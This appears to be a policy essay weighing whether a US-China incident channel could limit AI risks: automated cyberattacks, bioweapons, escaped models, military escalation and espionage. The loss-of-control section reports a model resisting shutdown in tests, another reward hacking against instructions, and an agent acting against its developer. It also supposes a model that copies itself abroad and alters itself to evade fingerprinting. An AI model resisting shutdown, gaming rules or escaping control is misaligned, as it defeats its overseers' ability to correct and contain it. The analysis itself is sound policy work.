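Criminals and hackers of unknown allegiance are already using AI to automate attacks. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, since at least October. It did not identify the attackers. Earlier that week CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

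One of these tools is ARTEX, an open-source program that the FBI said greatly reduces the time needed to link several attack techniques together (ABC News, *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026). In November the security company Bitdefender described a ransomware attack on European schools in which a person and an AI agent shared the work (Baciu, *3AM Hits European Schools*). It was the first such case the company had investigated.

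The best example of a shared problem is a hacker in Zhuhai, China, who connected an open-source agent program to a DeepSeek model and used it to look for weaknesses in systems across Asia. Poireault (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, reports that the agent chose which known software flaws to target but failed in all three attacks it attempted by itself. Working by hand, the hacker stole some data but did not take full control of any intended target. The hacker also tried models from Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax, and to a lesser extent tools from Anthropic and OpenAI.

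The targets were in three countries, including China. Chinese police had a victim to protect and a suspect within reach, but the researchers who traced the hacker worked for Palo Alto Networks, an American company. A private message from the US government giving the hacker's aliases and methods could have been quite useful to the Chinese authorities.

Governments can share much of this information without giving up anything valuable. The FBI's December warning lists 102 internet addresses and other traces of ARTEX (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Any network operator can search its own records for them without having to trust the FBI.

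A secret line to Beijing adds little to a public FBI warning, since Chinese defenders can read the warning themselves. The line would be more useful for information that would lose its value if published, such as the identity of a suspect who might flee. Lists of attackers' internet addresses also go out of date, because attackers can change addresses.

Time is a bigger problem. The FBI recommends that networks contain attacks automatically, which implies that waiting for a person to read a warning and decide what to do may take too long. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had warned in August that organisations were unprepared for the next AI attacks (Kapko, 2026, in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). A channel can probably help more with methods that attackers will use next month than with an attack already under way.

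### A warning cannot recall a model

Open weights limit what a channel can do about misuse, partly because developers can't see how downloaded copies are used and so have less to report. Anthropic could report the 2025 attacks only because the hackers were using its own service. DeepSeek can watch and cut off attackers who use its online service, but not those who switch to a downloaded copy.

Victims of AI attacks often can't tell which model was used. In July 2026, up to eight AI agents spent four days attacking Taiwan's government. They mapped 21 systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents ran on. Taiwan's defenders would therefore not have known which developer to ask for help.

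Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models, unlike some American companies, do not report criminal uses of their products. Beijing could change this for services that run on Chinese servers. A report from Z.ai or DeepSeek about an account it had closed would be useful to pass to Washington, and would show at least some of the misuse that outsiders cannot now see.

Once a government receives a warning about a downloaded model, it can repair software, watch for certain techniques or disconnect vulnerable machines. It cannot withdraw the model. The value of the warning therefore depends heavily on how long defenders have before the weights come out. Suppose organisations repair half of their remaining vulnerable machines every ten days:

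| Warning before release | Machines still vulnerable at release |
|---|---|
| None | 100 percent |
| 14 days | 38 percent |
| 60 days | 1.6 percent |

Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would fall in the middle row. Real repairs are slower and more uneven than the calculation assumes, and many old machines are never repaired. But the calculation shows why notice before a model's release is more useful than notice after it.

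Faster repairs also carry risks, because rushed fixes for flaws that AI has found can break systems, and published patches can help attackers. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to work backwards from security patches to the flaws they fix (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). An organisation that installs a patch late may therefore be in more danger than before the patch was released. Privately warning the operators of power grids or hospitals shortly before a patch's public release would reduce this danger, but only if the other government did not pass the details to its own hackers.

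### Biological weapons

The evidence that AI could help someone make a biological weapon comes from tests rather than known attacks. In one such test, DeepSeek's R1 scored above the human average on virology questions. But growing a virus takes much more than answering questions about one, so these results are a better reason to take precautions than to predict an attack soon.

Both governments would lose from an epidemic, since neither could count on keeping a pathogen out of its own cities. Unlike a cyberattack, a biological attack also takes time to prepare. Police and the companies that sell made-to-order DNA have a chance to notice while someone obtains materials, grows the organism and finds a way to spread it, so a warning that took two days to arrive could still be useful.

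The contents of the warning are a harder problem. If American testers found that a Chinese model could explain how to get past a particular obstacle in making a pathogen, they would naturally report the question, the answer and why the answer was right, but that report would itself be a guide. A safer warning would name the model and the general type of danger and ask the developer to run its own tests. With an open-weight model, scientists in the other country could also download it and check the claim themselves, without the developer's records.

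A message about a suspect could be simpler than one about a model, and it need not mention AI. A government could pass on the suspect's name, an order for materials and the reason for concern, as police forces already do with other serious crimes.

A channel would be much less useful after an outbreak. The United States and China have argued for years about the origin of Covid-19, and a phone line would not have settled that dispute. If officials suspected that someone had used AI to help create a new disease, the evidence might be in private chat records or on a computer running a downloaded model. Each government would want material that the other had strong reasons to withhold.

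A US-China channel could help prevent a biological attack by prompting tests and passing on the names of suspects, but it could do little to establish who was responsible for an attack.

### An advanced model out of control

The Medicare agent acted against OpenAI's wishes, but it did not keep itself running or set up lasting access. An advanced model that copied itself onto computers in several countries, and that its developer could not switch off, would be much more dangerous.

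Nobody has published evidence of such an escape, but some of the necessary abilities are appearing. In spring 2026, a version of Mythos Preview completed both of the British government's cyber ranges, including Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. It completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, even before Mythos Preview beat the trend. That rate is almost sixfold a year. But success on these undefended ranges does not show that a model could survive for long on the real internet.

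Chinese models also show some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers. V4 Pro tried to avoid being switched off in Concordia AI's tests, and the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after testers had told it not to. AsiaOne reports that Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result by breaking the rules. A model that cheats on a test wouldn't necessarily try to escape, but if it disobeys simple instructions, its operator has less reason to expect it to stop when told to.

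If a model escaped, both governments would have a strong interest in containing it, but their interests would not be identical. Suppose a copy of an unreleased American model turned up on a server in Shanghai. Washington would want Beijing to delete it, but Beijing might want to study it first because it would contain years of American research. Even if Beijing promised that the model was gone, Washington could never fully verify this, because someone might have kept another copy.

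A country that called for help after losing control of an AI system would be admitting a serious failure and telling its main rival where to find a valuable secret. Its officials might therefore spend hours deciding whether to call, at the time when a call would be most useful.

The two governments could reduce this drawback by agreeing in advance on what the first message would contain. For example, a developer could send a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that lets a data centre search for an exact copy without seeing the original. But changing a single number in the model changes the fingerprint, so a model that altered itself would be harder to find this way. Reports of the model's network traffic would also help, though they would be less reliable.

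A US-China channel could help contain an escaped model if one country warned the other early and the other helped honestly. But the developer would first have to notice the escape, which a channel cannot ensure. Sharing methods for monitoring AI agents beforehand would probably do more good than a plan to notify each other after an escape.

### What counts as a human decision

In war, AI could contribute to escalation by misreading a radar signal, recommending an attack or controlling a weapon that malfunctions. Both countries would lose if they fought because of a software error. Admiral Paparo's testimony in April 2026 is good evidence that militaries are using AI, but not that AI has already caused a crisis.

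The presidents' reported understanding in November was meant to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The difficulty begins with the word "decision". Before a missile hits a ship, somebody or something has to:

1. detect an object
2. identify it as a warship
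3. judge whether it is hostile
4. choose a weapon
5. authorise the attack
6. decide whether to call it off if the situation changes

An officer who took only the fifth step would satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, even with no independent way to find out that the "warship" is a ferry. Setting a minimum decision time would not be simple either, because a planner choosing a target for next week can take an hour, while a crew defending a ship against an incoming missile may have seconds.

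Even a precise rule would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images cannot show whether a person approved an attack. Looking at a drone would not tell an inspector much either, because the same aircraft can require human approval with one version of its software and not with another. The inspector would need to see the software, which the military would consider secret, and an engineer could replace it after the inspector left.

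Records of past decisions have the same weaknesses, since a military can forge them or choose which ones to show. Even an honest record is ambiguous, because it shows that an officer approved a target but not what the officer knew or thought. If an officer approved 500 of 500 recommended targets, the software might have been very accurate or the officer might not have been paying attention.

War would create further pressure to break the rule. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, its operator can no longer approve anything. The drone must then return, wait or act alone, and a commander who is losing a battle may prefer to let it act alone.

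A channel could help more with a visible malfunction than with general verification. If an American drone strayed towards a Chinese ship, an American officer could call to say that it was out of control and invite the Chinese crew to shoot it down. This would be easier to believe than a bare denial, because the Americans would lose a drone and could also withdraw nearby forces. The call would have to arrive within minutes, so a defence phone line that needs 48 hours' notice would not work. The crew might still prepare for an attack, because the call could be a trick.

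This use can work without a perfect definition of human control, but it requires officers to answer the phone during disputes between their governments, which is when they have most often failed to answer.

### Spying and deliberate attack

State hackers have also started to use Chinese AI. In August the Taiwanese research company TeamT5 said that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write malicious software. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) notes that the company could not always identify the model, but that DeepSeek's were popular with Chinese hackers. As a Taiwanese company, TeamT5 is not a neutral source. Still, open models appeal to state hackers for the same reasons they appeal to anyone else, namely low cost, high performance and few safeguards.

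On 5 December PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) reported that US officials thought China-affiliated hackers had most likely carried out recent attacks on CIA and FBI systems, using AI. The officials' evidence is not public.

The United States and China spy on each other, and the spy gains what the victim loses, so a channel cannot rely on either government treating espionage simply as a shared danger. A government that warned the other about its own spying would expose the operation, and a denial is nearly worthless because both governments expect spies to lie. The victim may also prefer to watch the intruders rather than tell the other government that it has found them.

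Contractors make it harder to separate crime from espionage. In August the US Justice Department seized internet domains behind two hacking platforms that a Chinese contractor group had operated since 2018. Lee reports that the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese military. If Washington asked Beijing to arrest such a group, it might be asking Chinese police to arrest another ministry's supplier. The Zhuhai hacker is a better candidate for a request because nobody has linked the hacker's campaign to the state.

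AI does add one danger that both governments might want to limit. An agent that a spy sends to copy files could damage a power company's network by mistake, and the victim might take the damage for the start of a war. After copying the Taiwanese personnel records, the agents moved on to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, though nothing in the published account suggests that they disrupted anything. The two governments could try to agree that certain systems, such as nuclear plants and hospitals, are off limits to autonomous agents. Such a promise would be hard to verify, and either government could easily deny breaking it. Its main use would be to give each government a reason to tell its own hackers to be careful.

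### How the November outages might have tested a line to Beijing

A series of American technology failures in November 2026 shows how little a denial can do. The failures came just before the Shenzhen meeting, when the incident channel was apparently not yet working. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give these dates and causes:

| November | What failed | Explanation from the organisation or US officials |
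|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft email and office services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, grounding flights for over four hours | A malfunction |
| 16 | Some JPMorgan Chase transactions | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple services | An internal update |
| 17 | A classified National Security Agency network | Maintenance, which the intelligence director linked to urgent security patches |

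The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. United Airlines and Marriott also had trouble that week and reported no sign of an attack.

On the afternoon of 13 November, though, an official in Washington might have seen two large failures in three days and wondered about a third. With a working line, the official could have called Beijing and asked whether China was responsible. Chinese officials would almost certainly have said no, whether or not it was true. Suppose the official had thought there was a 10 percent chance that China was responsible. If China would always deny it when innocent and 95 percent of the time when guilty, the denial should have lowered the estimate only to 9.5 percent.

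The official could have asked more productive questions. One was whether Chinese networks were failing in the same way, which might have pointed to a fault in software that both countries used. Another was whether any Chinese company had lost track of an AI agent. Beijing would have been embarrassed to admit this, so an admission would have been quite believable, but a no would have had the same weakness as the denial.

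Microsoft's engineers found the defect in their own network fix, and the bank found its own bug. No Chinese official could have supplied either explanation, because the relevant evidence was in the United States. For the outages, the most valuable message would probably have been from Washington to Beijing, saying that it did not suspect an attack and was not preparing to retaliate.

The CIA breach, which became public on 24 November, complicates the case further. By early December US officials were blaming China-affiliated hackers, though it is not clear when the intruders entered the system. A Chinese official who denied causing the outages could have been telling the truth while other parts of the Chinese state were spying on American agencies. If the official had also promised that no Chinese hackers were active in American government networks, US officials would soon have had reason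 to disbelieve the next call. Messages on such a line should therefore cover only what the caller can know.

### False confidence and lost secrets

Sceptics worry that an incident channel would make both governments feel safer than they are. Officials who can call Beijing may spend less on defences or assume that nothing has happened because nobody has called. The Medicare case supports this concern. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in early September, weeks after OpenAI's security team learned of the breach. Marles said that Altman did not mention it, so the Australians learned nothing from the meeting about what had happened to their own systems.

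The best way to avoid false confidence in the channel is to measure whether it works. Each government could make unannounced test calls at night and on weekends, and record how long the other took to find someone who understood the question. They could also exchange a few minor incidents every month. Once that was routine, officials should treat a year without reports from a large AI industry as a sign of poor reporting. Both countries would still need domestic defences, but they would be less likely to overestimate a channel they test regularly than one they announce at a summit and never use.

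Sceptics also fear that the talks will help the rival's spies. A notice about an attack can reveal what the sender can detect. A notice about an unpatched flaw in widely used software gives the recipient a way to attack everyone else who uses it. Both countries face this danger, and it is greatest for the detailed reports that defenders would find most useful.

The governments could limit the loss by deciding before a crisis which information to share and when. They could freely share anything they would be willing to publish, such as the FBI's list of addresses. They could also report a flaw in the recipient's own server, as OpenAI did in Australia, because the recipient has more reason to repair it than to exploit it. They could hold back flaws in software that both countries use until a repair is ready. The channel would then carry less intelligence, but it would be useless for some emergencies,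 and officials would need permission to make exceptions.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that the US and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's value for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Her objection applies more to joint limits than to a modest step like notifying each other about a runaway AI agent.

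The sceptics are most persuasive about espionage and military promises, where a government can gain by lying and checking is hard. They are less persuasive about accidents, which a victim can often confirm from its own records. The table ranks the six risks by how much a channel could reduce them, regardless of how much harm each could do. Cross-border accidents rank above crime because the developer's country may be the only one that knows the cause of an accident, whereas governments can publish many warnings about criminals without a channel.

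| Risk, from most to least help | Do both lose? | Can one warn safely? | Can the other check? | Is there time? | What a channel could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents causing damage across borders | Usually | Yes, with a short technical notice | Often, in the victim's records | Often, if the developer is watching | Explain the cause and get the agent switched off |
| 2. Cyberattacks by criminals or terrorists | Mostly | Yes, for suspects and traces of attacks | Often | Sometimes | Speed up defence and arrests, but not recall a model |
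| 3. AI-assisted biological weapons | Yes | Only without technical details | Partly | Probably, before an attack | Prompt tests and pass on suspects' names |
| 4. Loss of control of an advanced model | Yes, though one may want a copy | With difficulty | Poorly | Perhaps not | Ask for help with containment |
| 5. Military escalation | Yes, if it is accidental | Yes, for a malfunction | Poorly, except from visible behaviour | Minutes at most | Say that an event was unintended |
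| 6. State espionage or deliberate attack | No | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Set a few limits and pass on complaints |
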